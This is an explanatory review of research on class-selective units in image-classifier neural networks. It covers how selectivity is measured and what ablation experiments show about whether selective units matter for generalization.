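# Class selectivity of single units and its importance for generalization in image classifiers

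## Selective units and the question of whether they matter

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "tabby cat" or "fire engine". It computes these scores with thousands of small computing elements called units. Some units respond much more strongly to pictures of one class than to pictures of the others. This is called class selectivity. A unit that is active for dogs and almost nothing else seems to be the part of the network that recognizes dogs, and many attempts to explain networks start from this idea. Most of the experiments that tested it date from 2018 to 2023 and used networks that are small or old by current standards.

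### From pixels to class scores

In its simplest form, a unit multiplies each output of the layer below by a weight, adds up the products and passes the total through a fixed function, usually ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the unit's activation. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives a toy example with inputs of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. A unit with weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 gets a total of 0.666, which ReLU leaves unchanged. A second unit, with weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92, gets about −3 and outputs zero. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps until the network's scores match the labels people have given to a set of example pictures.

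In a fully connected layer, every unit takes input from the whole layer below in this way. In a convolutional layer, each filter is a small grid of weights that slides across the image, or across the output of the layer below, and computes a weighted sum of the patch at each position. The results form a grid of numbers called a feature map, with high values wherever the filter's pattern appears. Some researchers use "neuron" for the whole map, and others use it for a single position in the map. *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) uses "unit" for one neuron in a fully connected layer and for one whole feature map in a convolutional layer.

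*Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) describes how the layers of AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, fit together. The input is a picture 224 pixels square. The first convolutional layer slides 96 filters over it, each 11 pixels across, in steps of four pixels. A pooling layer follows some of the convolutional layers and shrinks their maps by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. The fifth convolutional layer has 256 filters, whose maps feed two fully connected layers of 4,096 units each. The last layer has 1,000 units, one per class, and a softmax function turns their outputs into probabilities.

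The units of the last layer are class-selective by design. The open question concerns the hidden layers, where units have no assigned class.

Three standard techniques recur in the experiments. Batch normalization steadies training by rescaling each unit's activations to a standard average and spread across the images in the current training batch. Dropout sets randomly chosen outputs to zero with a fixed probability during training, to discourage the network from depending on any one of them. A residual (or skip) connection adds the input of a block of layers to the block's output, so the block only has to supply a correction. Networks built from such blocks are called ResNets. Deleting a unit inside a block leaves the input carried by the skip connection unchanged, which may partly explain why some deletions do little harm.

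### Memorizing and generalizing

Training accuracy is the share of the training pictures that the network labels correctly. Test accuracy is the share it labels correctly among pictures from the same source that were not used in training, and "generalization" in this literature usually means test accuracy. High training accuracy does not guarantee high test accuracy. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained a small version of the Inception network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, once with the true labels and once with every label replaced by a random one. Training accuracy reached 100% both times. Test accuracy was 85.75% with the true labels and 9.78% with the random ones, about what guessing would give. The network, its size and the training procedure were the same in both runs, so none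 of these can explain why only one generalized.

A network trained on random labels can only learn which label goes with which picture, so the second network must have memorized. It is less clear what memorizing means inside a network. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) does not formally define memorization, but studies it by training networks on random data. Its textbook example of a memorizing method is the nearest-neighbour rule, which stores every example and gives a new item the label of the most similar stored one.

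Networks trained on random labels do not seem to apply a shared nearest-neighbour rule or store each picture separately. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained 20 convolutional networks on the same random CIFAR-10 labels, each from different random starting weights. The networks ended up agreeing almost perfectly on the training pictures. On new pictures, their predictions grew increasingly confident but disagreed more and more, whereas networks trained on true labels kept agreeing. If all 20 networks had applied the same nearest-neighbour rule, they would have agreed on the new pictures too. With a larger training set, the networks needed fewer showings of each picture to learn its label, so they were not storing each picture separately from the rest. This happened even with random pixels in place of photographs, at least when batch size and learning rate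 stayed fixed, and Attri and Guth do not know why.

Morcos and colleagues applied this contrast to single units. They reasoned that a network that memorizes its training images must use more of its capacity than one that has learned their structure, so disturbing a random unit is more likely to damage something the memorizing network depends on.

### Where the interest in single units came from

Neuroscientists were asking what single cells respond to long before these networks existed. In 1958 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel were recording from single cells in a cat's visual cortex, and the light and dark spots they used as stimuli had produced no response. *The life of the cortical column* includes Hubel's recollection that when they slid a black dot into the apparatus, "the cell went off like a machine gun". Their work established that cells early in the visual pathway respond to edges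 and bars at particular orientations. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* (Rey, Ison and colleagues, 2014) recounts that cells further along respond to more complex things, such as faces.

The extreme of this progression, the "grandmother cell", got its name from a joke. Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, traces the term to a 1969 lecture in which the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin told of a fictional surgeon who removed the cells that encoded a patient's mother and then moved on to "grandmother cells". Barwich argues that the idea caught on because it drew together what physiologists were already finding: selective cells, specialized regions, and more specialization at each later stage of processing.

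Decades later, recordings from epilepsy patients with implanted electrodes revealed something that looked close to the joke. The best-known neuron fired at seven different pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston. But according to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, it also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*, and did not respond when Aniston appeared next to Brad Pitt. Rey and colleagues describe screening sessions of about 100 pictures, so a cell that responds to only one person in a session may well respond to many things that were not shown.

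An artificial network removes that limit, since an experimenter can show every picture to every unit. It also allows a more direct method, proposed by Dumitru Erhan in 2009 and later known as activation maximization, which starts from a random picture and changes its pixels step by step to raise the activation of one chosen unit. The unit responds very strongly to the resulting picture. Feucht and Bau report that in a network for handwritten digits, early units seemed to respond most to lines and curves in particular places, while late units responded to entire digits.

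The "cat" unit in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2011) made the idea popular. The network was an autoencoder rather than a classifier, and it learned to reconstruct unlabeled frames from 10 million YouTube videos. Its best cat unit separated cat faces from other pictures with about 75% accuracy. Always answering "no cat" would have scored 64.8%, so the unit was a fairly weak cat detector. The best face unit reached 81.7% against the same baseline, and fell to 72.5% when the researchers retrained the network without the frames that contained faces. Selective units can therefore arise from what is common in the pictures, without class labels.

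Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, found comparable units in a classifier. They trained AlexNet on 2.4 million photographs of 205 kinds of scene, took the 60 images that most strongly activated each unit, and asked paid online workers what those images had in common. Of the 256 units in the last pooling layer, 15 matched buildings, 9 matched people, 6 matched lamps (each a different type), and 115 matched no object.

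The labels in that experiment named scenes, not objects, so a unit that responds to lamps shows feature selectivity, a preference for some visual property that need not match any class. Morcos and colleagues measure class selectivity, which is narrower, with an index from 0, for a unit that responds equally to every class, to 1, for a unit that responds to only one class.

### Existence, reliance and need

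By 2018 neuroscientists had grown less sure that they should focus on clearly tuned cells. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, review recordings in which such cells are relatively uncommon and cells with ambiguous responses carry much of the information an animal needs for its task. The same doubt arose about artificial networks. They reliably develop class-selective units, but that does not mean the units are useful. Morcos and colleagues found that a unit's selectivity was a poor predictor of how much deleting it hurt the network's performance.

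Debates over whether selective units "matter" may concern any of three claims: that such units exist in a trained network, that the network relies on them for its answers, or that it had to learn them to do well. Evidence for one claim is often weak evidence for the others, and each needs a different kind of experiment.

To test whether selective units exist, researchers run labelled pictures through the network, without altering it, and compare a unit's responses across classes. Gale and colleagues examined hidden units in AlexNet and found that the most selective ones missed many pictures of their supposed class, responded to many pictures of other classes, or both. They concluded that the hidden layers contain no object detectors, disagreeing with Zhou and colleagues. Much of the disagreement is about how strictly to define a detector.

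Testing whether a trained network relies on a unit requires intervening on the network. In an ablation, the experimenter removes the unit's influence, usually by setting its output to zero, and measures how much accuracy drops. The drop is hard to interpret without a comparison, because removing almost any unit may do some damage. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) reports such a comparison for an audio model, in which silencing neurons specific to certain musical genres disrupted genre classification more than silencing randomly chosen neurons did. This is evidence that the model relies on those neurons, but image classifiers need their own tests.

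A small fall in accuracy after deleting a unit is harder to interpret than a large one. If ten units all carry the same information about dogs, deleting any one of them barely affects accuracy. An experimenter who stopped there would conclude that dog-selective units do not matter, although deleting all ten might ruin the network's accuracy on dogs. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, warn of this redundancy. They also point out that the network's other weights were learned with the deleted unit present, a limit that no refinement of ablation can remove. A large fall in accuracy therefore shows that this network came to depend on the unit, but not whether a network without such a unit could have learned to do just as well.

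To find out whether networks need selective units, researchers have to change the training. Leavitt and Morcos add a term to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes, to lower or raise the units' average selectivity, and then compare test accuracy. If networks need selective units, lowering selectivity should reduce accuracy. If selectivity is a by-product, accuracy should stay the same, and if selectivity hurts generalization, accuracy should rise.

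Some experiments fall between these designs, deleting parts of a trained network and then training it further. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) reports that accuracy never fully returned after the largest 10% of weights were removed. Nearly all of the lasting loss came from the top 0.1%, and the network recovered completely from losing the other bands of weights. The experiment deleted individual weights, so its result doesn't bear directly on units. This design can show whether a network can replace what it lost, but that network has already learned once with those parts in place.

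Changing the training also has a limitation, because it can show that a task doesn't require selective units but not whether an ordinary network relies on them. Suppose a network trained under a penalty on selectivity spreads its information about dogs over fifty units and classifies dogs as well as a network trained without the penalty. The network trained without the penalty may still route everything it computes about dogs through one selective unit.

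## How class selectivity is measured

Researchers need to measure how selective each unit in a network is before they can delete the selective units or train the network not to form them. They use several measures, which often give conflicting results. A unit can score close to the maximum on one and close to zero on another.

### The selectivity index

The index that Morcos and colleagues introduced in 2018 adapts a formula that neuroscientists use for single cells. To compute it for one unit, the researcher runs a set of labelled test images through the network and records the unit's activation after ReLU. If the unit is a feature map, the researcher averages the map over all its positions, which leaves one number per image. Averaging those numbers over the images of each class gives one mean per class. The last step compares the highest class mean, *a*, with the mean over all the other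 classes, *b*:

index = (*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b*)

Suppose a unit's mean activation is 6 for dogs, its top class, and 2 across all other classes. Its selectivity index is (6 − 2) / (6 + 2), or 0.5. Doubling every activation would not change the index, because it depends only on the ratio of the two means. An index of 0.5 always means that the unit responds three times as strongly to its top class as to the rest.

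Typical values are lower than that. With ordinary training, Leavitt and Morcos found a mean index of 0.22 in ResNet20, trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, and 0.35 in ResNet18, trained on the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of the ImageNet photo collection. A unit with an index of 0.22 responds about 1.6 times as strongly to its top class as to the others, and a unit with 0.35 about twice as strongly, so both prefer one class but still respond to others.

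Each of the averages discards information. Imagine a feature map with 100 positions, where every activation is 0.1 except that one position rises to 10 on dog pictures. The map's average is then about 0.2 for dogs and 0.1 for everything else, so the index is 0.33. Using the map's maximum instead of its average would give an index of 0.98. Lado and Dobs (2025), in *Selective Is Selective, or Not?*, looked for face-selective feature maps in VGG-16, an older convolutional network, which they studied in a version trained to recognize both faces and objects. They consistently found fewer such maps when they averaged each map than when they took its maximum.

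Averaging over a class hides how a unit's responses vary within it. A mean of 5 for dogs could come from a unit that responds at 5 to every dog, or from one that responds at 50 to one dog in ten and at 0 to the rest. Averaging over all the other classes also hides whether the unit responds strongly to one of them or weakly to all of them.

The formula also assumes that activations are never negative. ReLU guarantees this, but many newer activation functions do not, and if *b* is negative the index can exceed 1. Leavitt and Morcos avoided this in one experiment by subtracting each unit's lowest activation from all its activations. However, adding or subtracting a constant changes the index even when the differences between classes stay the same. For CLIP, a family of networks that learn from captioned pictures, *Feature contamination* (2024) instead puts absolute values in the denominator.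 This keeps the index from exceeding 1, but any unit with a positive top-class mean and a negative overall mean scores almost exactly 1, regardless of the gap between the two means. This variant also compares the top class with the mean over all classes, including the top one. A unit that fires for only one of ten classes would therefore score 0.82 instead of 1, so values from the two formulas are not comparable.

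### Measures from information theory, and sparseness

Another approach is to measure how much information a unit's response *T* gives about the image's class *Y*. This quantity, called mutual information, is *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y*|*T*), the uncertainty about the class before seeing the response minus the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

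Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, computed this for small fully connected networks. They reduced each response to a single bit, counting a ReLU unit as "on" if its activation was above zero and "off" otherwise. Finer divisions made little difference to most of their results.

They also proposed a measure that is closer in spirit to the selectivity index. For each class, it compares how often the unit is on for images of that class, *p*, with how often it is on over all images, *q*. The gap between the two, in bits, is their Kullback-Leibler divergence:

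*p* log₂(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log₂((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

Kullback-Leibler selectivity is the largest of these gaps across classes. Mutual information is the average of the same gaps, weighted by how common each class is. So a unit that sharply distinguishes one class can have high Kullback-Leibler selectivity but low mutual information, particularly when there are many classes.

Sparseness is a simpler measure that ignores class labels: the share of images that do not activate the unit. Leavitt and Morcos call a unit sparse if that share is at least half.

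A unit can score high on one of these measures and low on another. For example, suppose a test set has 10,000 images, with 1,000 in each of ten classes, and a unit is either on, with an activation of 1, or off, with an activation of 0. If it fires for every image of one class and no others, *a* is 1, *b* is 0 and the index is 1. Without the unit's activation, the uncertainty about an image's class is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. The unit fires for one image in ten, which identifies the class. For the rest, nine classes remain possible, which leaves 3.17 bits of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is 2.85 bits, so the unit supplies only 0.47 bits of information about the class.

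Suppose the unit instead fires equally for five of the ten classes. Whichever of the five counts as the top class, four of the other nine also have a mean of 1, so *b* is 4/9 and the index falls to 0.38. But whether the unit fires or not, it now cuts the possible classes from ten to five, which gives exactly 1 bit of information about the class, about twice as much as the unit with the perfect index gives.

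| What the unit responds to | Index | Mutual information (bits) | Kullback-Leibler selectivity (bits) | Images that leave it silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every image of one class | 1 | 0.47 | 3.32 | 90% |
| Every image of five classes | 0.38 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Ten images of one class | 1 | 0.003 | 0.02 | 99.9% |
| Every image, equally | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

Leavitt and Morcos raise the case of the unit in the third row, which is nearly useless for recognizing its class because it misses 990 of the 1,000 images. Its index is still perfect because all of its activity falls within one class.

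Very different units can score low on the index. A dead unit, one that never responds, would give 0/0, so Leavitt and Morcos add a tiny constant to the denominator to make the result 0. A unit that responds identically to every image also scores 0, and a unit that carries useful information about many classes can score low too. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge this last limitation, but argue that the index measures how well a unit separates classes and matches what earlier researchers meant by a selective unit. A low average index in a layer can therefore mean that the layer spreads its class information over many units, or that many of its units are dead.

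The selectivity index and mutual information can also disagree in real networks. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, Morcos and colleagues found that batch normalization raised the average mutual information between feature maps and the class but lowered the maps' selectivity index. Someone who measured only the index might have concluded that batch normalization removes class information from units.

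### Why the number of classes matters

If a unit fires equally for *k* out of *C* classes and is silent for the rest, its index is (*C* − *k*) / (*C* + *k* − 2). With ten classes, a unit that fires for one class scores 1, a unit that fires for two scores 0.8, and a unit that fires for three scores 0.64.

On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the selectivity index barely falls when a unit responds to several classes instead of one. A unit that fires equally for ten classes and not at all for the rest scores 990/1,008, or about 0.98, because the index averages its responses to the other nine classes with 990 zeros. A unit that fires equally for 100 classes still scores 0.82, higher than a unit that fires equally for two classes on CIFAR-10, though few people would call it class-selective.

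An index of 0.8 means something different in a ten-class network than in a thousand-class one. This makes it risky to compare the selectivity of networks trained on different datasets, or to treat a high score on ImageNet as evidence that a unit responds to only one class.

### How far the measures disagree in AlexNet

Gale, Blything and colleagues (2019), in *Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units*, tested four measures on the same units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer and fully connected layers. They ran about 1.2 million ImageNet photographs through the network and used the 721,536 that it classified correctly.

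Gale and colleagues used several measures, including the selectivity index and precision. Precision is the largest share of a unit's most strongly activating images that belongs to any one class. Zhou and colleagues had relied on human raters to measure it, and called a unit an object detector if its precision was above 75%. Gale and colleagues used the top 100 images and the ImageNet labels. They also counted "localist" units, which respond more strongly to every image of one class than to any image outside it. They introduced a graded version of this test called top-class selectivity, which is the share of a class's images that activate the unit more strongly than any image from any other class does.

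| Layer of AlexNet | Mean index | Mean precision | Mean top-class selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last convolutional layer | 0.49 | 9.6% | below 0.25% |
| First fully connected layer | 0.84 | 12.1% | below 0.25% |
| Second fully connected layer | 0.85 | 15.4% | below 0.25% |

The fully connected layers appear to be full of class-selective units when measured by the index, but they contain almost none when measured by top-class selectivity. No hidden unit was localist.

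Gale and colleagues also recomputed the index as if each unit's second-best class were its best. This score should be much lower if a unit is selective for only one class, but it fell only from 0.844 to 0.821 in the first fully connected layer and from 0.848 to 0.831 in the second. One unit scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, yet the most common class among its top 100 images was orangutans, with 14. Given how the index is calculated for 1,000 classes, such results would be expected if units commonly respond to a fair number of classes.

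A different weakness of precision is that it considers only the images that activate a unit most strongly. One unit in the first fully connected layer had a precision of 95% for Monarch butterflies, well above the threshold for an object detector. But AlexNet had correctly classified roughly 1,240 Monarch photographs, so the 95 in the top 100 were only about 8% of them. The unit's responses to the rest ranged down to zero, which was the most common response, even though the photographs that produced it were still easy to recognize as Monarchs. A very strong response from this unit is therefore very good evidence that a photograph shows a Monarch, but a response of zero is poor evidence that it doesn't.

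The 2019 study also used activation maximization to make 100 synthetic images for each of about 3,300 units and asked 333 people whether each set had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80% of viewers said yes for only 4.3% of the units in the last convolutional layer and 3.1% in the first fully connected layer, compared with 59.3% in the output layer. Among these hidden units, the object people named matched the unit's top class by the index for none of the convolutional units and about 19% of the fully connected ones.

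Gale and colleagues point out that a single picture from another class can ruin a unit's top-class selectivity score if it happens to excite the unit, and their collection had more than 700,000 pictures. The mean score was only about 5% in AlexNet's output layer before the softmax, even though each unit there has an assigned class. The goldfinch unit, for example, scored 8.4% although it responded fairly strongly to almost every goldfinch. A higher score isn't necessary for correct classification, because the network labels a picture "goldfinch" whenever the goldfinch unit's response exceeds those of the other 999 output units on that picture, regardless of how the unit responds to other pictures. After the softmax, which compares the units, the same unit scored 95.2%. Because the output units score so low before the softmax, top-class selectivity is too strict to settle whether hidden units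 are selective in any useful sense.

Leavitt and Morcos object to top-class selectivity for a different reason. They argue that it ties a unit's score to the network's accuracy, which makes it unsuitable for experiments on how selectivity affects accuracy.

In 2020 Gale and colleagues extended the comparison to network dissection, which checks a unit's active regions against hand-drawn outlines of objects, and to two standard measures from signal detection. The hit rate is the share of a class's images that push the unit above some threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the share of all other images that do. Reporting both rates accounts for misses, which precision ignores, and for variation in responses within a class, which the index ignores. They also examined units in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet that other researchers had described as detectors, including "bus detectors". As in AlexNet, they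 found these units poor at distinguishing images with the object from images without it.

That verdict applies to detectors in the ordinary sense, meaning units that respond reliably when the object is present and only then. Units could still carry partial evidence about a class, which the network could combine with evidence from other units. The critique is also stronger for ImageNet than for CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, so the index can overstate a unit's selectivity much less. Still, Gale and colleagues suggest that the index's flaws may help explain why Morcos and colleagues found high-scoring units to be no more important than others. If many of those units were not selective, deleting them was a weak test of whether selectivity matters.

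Newer comparisons still show this kind of disagreement. Lado and Dobs applied four measures of face selectivity to their VGG-16. When they scored each position in a feature map separately, a ratio index like that of Morcos and colleagues classed up to 20% of positions as face-selective, using a cut-off of 0.3, or roughly twice the response to faces as to other things. Three statistical measures classed at most 3% as face-selective. When they scored whole feature maps, d-prime gave the highest share, at up to 35% of maps. This measure divides the gap between the mean responses to faces and to other things by the spread of the responses. Lado and Dobs then took 96 maps chosen by each measure and trained a simple classifier on each set alone to distinguish 100 people. The sets did about equally well, so the choice of measure had little effect on how much the chosen maps revealed about the faces.

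### Selectivity rises with depth

The measures mostly agree on one pattern, that units in later layers are more class-selective. Morcos and colleagues found this in an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet. In AlexNet, the index, precision and top-class selectivity all increased towards the output.

The pattern also appears in networks without convolutions. Amjad and colleagues trained fully connected networks on small images of handwritten digits or clothing, 50 for each setting, and found that mutual information rose from the first hidden layer to the second. Kullback-Leibler selectivity rose too, but for clothing only when they recorded more than one bit per response. On CIFAR-10 the trend was much less clear. Amjad and colleagues suspect that many units in those layers were inactive or uninformative, which would lower the scores.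 In the VGG-16 that Lado and Dobs studied, only the ratio index rose clearly with depth.

A plausible reason that selectivity rises with depth is that early units respond to things like edges and patches of colour, which appear in pictures of every class, so it takes many of these units together to identify a dog. Later layers combine their outputs until single units carry a good deal of class information on their own. The amount of class information that can be read from one unit increases, even though the data processing inequality implies that a layer cannot hold more information about the class than the layer it takes its input from. Ranking all the units in a network by selectivity therefore partly ranks them by depth, which complicates the deletion experiments.

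### Why the index does not measure feature selectivity

The index groups images by class label, so it detects a preference for a visual property only if that property correlates with the labels. Suppose a unit in a CIFAR-10 network responds to wheels, and wheels are visible only in the pictures of cars and trucks. The unit fires for two of the ten classes and scores 0.8, although it has no preference for either class itself. A unit that responds only to vertical edges would score close to 0 if vertical edges were equally common in all ten classes, even if it were sharply tuned. A unit that responds to open water might score near 1 for ships without responding to ships at all. Morcos and colleagues say that they did not measure feature selectivity and that their results may not apply to it.

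To measure a unit's selectivity for a feature, researchers have to vary the feature itself. In *IRIS*, Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026) did this for orientation by showing vision transformers striped patterns at 36 orientations and recording each unit's response to each. To calculate their index, they treat each response as an arrow whose length is the strength of the response and whose direction is twice the angle of the stripes, because stripes look the same after half a turn. The index is the length of the arrows' sum divided by the total of their individual lengths. Equal responses to all orientations cancel out and give 0, while a response to only one orientation gives 1.

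Orientation selectivity followed a different pattern from class selectivity. In most of the transformers, it was strongest in the early to middle layers and weakened in the deeper ones. The main exception was a network trained to fill in hidden parts of images, whose activations reflected orientation increasingly closely up to the last layer. If class selectivity rises with depth in these transformers, as it does in convolutional networks, then the layers with the most class selectivity have little orientation selectivity and vice versa, so results about class-selective units can't be assumed to apply to orientation-selective units.

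Recent work on large models has moved away from class labels because many of these models do not learn from a fixed list of classes. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) studied vision models with 80 million to 5 billion parameters, using a vision-language model, which takes in both images and text, to judge how selective their neurons were. They concentrated on "Rosetta neurons", whose responses closely match those of a neuron in a separately trained model. Rosetta neurons were more selective in larger models, while the other neurons remained less selective. They also made up a smaller share of the total, because their number grew only about three to five times when the total number of neurons grew tenfold. Selectivity here means responding to any single coherent concept, so the finding does not show that class selectivity,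 as Morcos and colleagues defined it, also increases with model size.

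## Deleting units and measuring overall accuracy

A unit's selectivity index describes how the unit responds, but not whether the rest of the network uses that response. To find out, Morcos and colleagues deleted units from trained networks and measured how much accuracy fell. They compared different networks to see whether those that generalize better lose less accuracy when units are deleted. They also compared units within a network to see whether deleting a selective unit reduces accuracy more than deleting an unselective one. Neither result follows from the other, although the two are easy to confuse.

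### Three networks and two ways to delete a unit

Their smallest network was a multilayer perceptron, a stack of fully connected layers, trained to recognize the handwritten digits in MNIST. It had two hidden layers, each with between 128 and 2,048 units depending on the experiment. The next was a convolutional network with 11 layers, trained on CIFAR-10. Its layers grew from 64 feature maps near the input to 512 near the output, 2,816 in all. The largest was a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet, where an answer counted as right if the correct label was among the five highest-scoring classes. Both convolutional networks used batch normalization, except in experiments that tested leaving it out.

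To delete a unit, the researchers fixed its activation at the same value for every image and left the weights unchanged. To delete a feature map, they fixed the activations at all of its positions.

The researchers compared two ways of deleting units in CIFAR-10 networks: fixing feature maps at zero and fixing them at their average activations. Using the averages did significantly more damage, so they used zero from then on. They don't explain this result, although an average might seem closer to a unit's typical output. One likely reason is that ReLU units often output zero. For example, if a unit outputs 10 for one picture in ten and 0 for the rest, its average is 1, a value it never produces. Fixing it at 1 gives the wrong output for every picture, while fixing it at 0 gives the right output for 90% of them.

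Deleting one unit usually changes accuracy very little, so Morcos and colleagues compared whole networks using cumulative ablation. They deleted more and more units in a random order and recorded the accuracy at each step. The curve starts at the intact network's accuracy and ends at chance, which is about 10% for ten equally common classes. In most orders, accuracy should fall earlier for a network that depends heavily on a few units than for one that relies on many. They used ten random orders so that one unusual order would not determine the result. In the MNIST network they deleted units from every hidden layer, but in the other two networks they deleted only feature maps from the last three layers.

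### Networks that memorize collapse sooner

Morcos and colleagues shuffled the labels of a chosen fraction of the training pictures to get networks that had memorized to different degrees. They measured accuracy on the training pictures because networks can't generalize from shuffled labels. Every network's accuracy on those pictures was close to 100% before any units were deleted.

In all three designs, networks trained with shuffled labels lost accuracy after fewer deletions than networks trained with true labels. Shuffling a larger fraction of the labels did not always make accuracy fall sooner, but the gap between true and shuffled labels was clear.

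The researchers had expected this result because they thought a memorizing network would use more of its units. They reasoned from description length, the amount of information it takes to write down what a network has learned. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures, and a random choice among ten labels takes about 3.3 bits to record. A network that has learned fully shuffled labels must therefore hold about 166,000 bits, since no rule can shorten the list. True labels depend on what is in the pictures, so a much shorter rule may produce most of them. The argument is a rough intuition, and it assumes that the memorizing network fills a fair part of its capacity. A very large network might memorize everything in a small fraction of its units and stay accurate after most deletions.

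Deletion tests only the directions that line up with single units, but a network can also carry information in directions that are weighted combinations of many units' activations. To disturb these, the researchers added random noise to every unit at once, scaled to each unit's normal variation, and increased it step by step. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the networks trained on shuffled labels were again much more easily disrupted. This strengthens the deletion result, but it also means that memorizing networks may collapse under deletion more because they are fragile in general than because they depend especially on single units.

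Shuffled labels force a network to memorize, so the pattern might have been specific to that case. Morcos and colleagues therefore trained 200 networks with the same design on CIFAR-10 with its true labels. The networks differed only in their random starting weights, the order of the training images, and the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. The five networks that generalized best withstood deletions better than the five that generalized worst.

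The 200 networks seemed to fall into separate clusters, with a sudden jump in robustness between them, though within a cluster, networks that generalized better were also more robust. The researchers suspect the jump appears because training found only a limited variety of solutions. They varied the learning rate to get a wide range of test accuracies, and learning rate could affect robustness and generalization separately. The experiment shows that robustness and generalization are correlated on ordinary data, but not that relying less on single units causes a network to generalize.

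A correlation can still be useful for prediction. The area under a cumulative ablation curve is roughly the average accuracy over all levels of deletion. Morcos and colleagues trained 192 more CIFAR-10 networks, two for each of 96 combinations of learning rate and batch size, and compared this area with test accuracy. Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and −1 when one reverses the other, was 0.914. They then repeatedly drew 48 of the combinations at random and chose the one with the largest area. Its test accuracy was the highest of the 48 in 13% of draws, among the top five in 83% and among the top ten in 98%. Choosing at random would give about 2%, 10% and 21%. On average, the chosen network's test accuracy was within about one percentage point of the best available.

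The area also tracked generalization while a single network trained. In an MNIST network, it began to fall at the same point that the loss on test pictures began to diverge from the loss on training pictures, which usually means a network has started to memorize. In principle, someone with too few labelled pictures to set any aside could use deletions to decide when to stop training. The researchers present this as a proof of principle on simple datasets.

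Later work on deleting weights supports the general pattern. Kuhn, Lyle and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness to Pruning Predicts Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, measured the smallest fraction of a network's weights that they could keep without raising its training loss by more than 10%. Across a large set of convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, those that could lose a larger fraction of their weights generalized better. The fraction matters here rather than the number of weights, since wider networks kept more weights but a smaller share of their total, and still generalized better.

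Kuhn and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect this, by extending an existing bound on the generalization gap, the difference between a network's error on new pictures and its error on the training pictures. If a fraction α of the weights can go at random without much harm to training performance, the expected gap of the randomly thinned networks is at most

√{ [ (1 − α)‖*w*‖²/2 + log(*m*/δ) + log *c* ] / [ 2(*m* − 1) ] }

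Here ‖*w*‖² is the sum of the squared weights, *m* is the number of training pictures, δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails, and *c* is the number of values of α tried. The bound shrinks as α rises. For many large networks it is too loose to guarantee anything. Kuhn and colleagues treat it as motivation for their experiments, not as an explanation of the results.

### Dropout and batch normalization

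Morcos and colleagues suspected that dropout would give only limited protection against the loss of units, although silencing random units throughout training seems likely to make a network rely less on any single one. A memorizing network with spare capacity can copy the information in one unit to several others. But training only encourages enough copies to withstand the usual rate of dropout, because additional copies bring no further benefit.

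They tested this on MNIST, training networks with dropout rates of 10%, 20% and 30% on either true or fully shuffled labels. All of the networks lost little training accuracy until the share of deleted units reached the dropout rate used in training. Beyond that point, the networks trained on shuffled labels soon began to fail, while those trained on true labels stayed accurate much longer. Among the networks trained on true labels, the dropout rate made little difference to robustness. Dropout did make memorizing harder, since networks with shuffled labels needed more training and reached worse solutions at higher rates. But it didn't make the networks that still memorized the labels any more robust to deletions beyond the dropout rate used in training.

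Batch normalization had a broader effect, although it was not designed to protect against deletion. CIFAR-10 networks trained with it were consistently and substantially more robust to cumulative ablation than those trained without it. Batch normalization also lowers the selectivity of feature maps, so Morcos and colleagues propose that it may help networks generalize partly by discouraging the concentration of class information in single units.

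This is a reasonable guess, but the experiment cannot isolate that mechanism. Batch normalization also changes the scale of activations, the speed of training and the number of dead maps, any of which might affect robustness. Robustness to deletion also doesn't always mean less memorizing. The convolutional networks that memorized shuffled labels had batch normalization, yet their accuracy still collapsed early as units were deleted. *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks* (2026) has since linked the technique to more memorization.

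### Selective units were no more important than others

To compare units within networks, Morcos and colleagues used networks trained on true labels. They deleted one unit at a time, recorded how much the loss on test images rose, and compared that rise with the unit's selectivity index. If networks depend on their selective units, deleting the units with the highest index should raise the loss most.

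In the MNIST network, the correlation was 0.095, which is close to zero, and deleting many of the highly selective units had almost no effect. Dead units could account for some of this small correlation, since they have an index of 0 and deleting them changes nothing. In the ImageNet network, deleting highly selective feature maps was no more harmful than deleting unselective ones. In the CIFAR-10 network, the correlation was −0.428, so the more selective maps tended to matter less.

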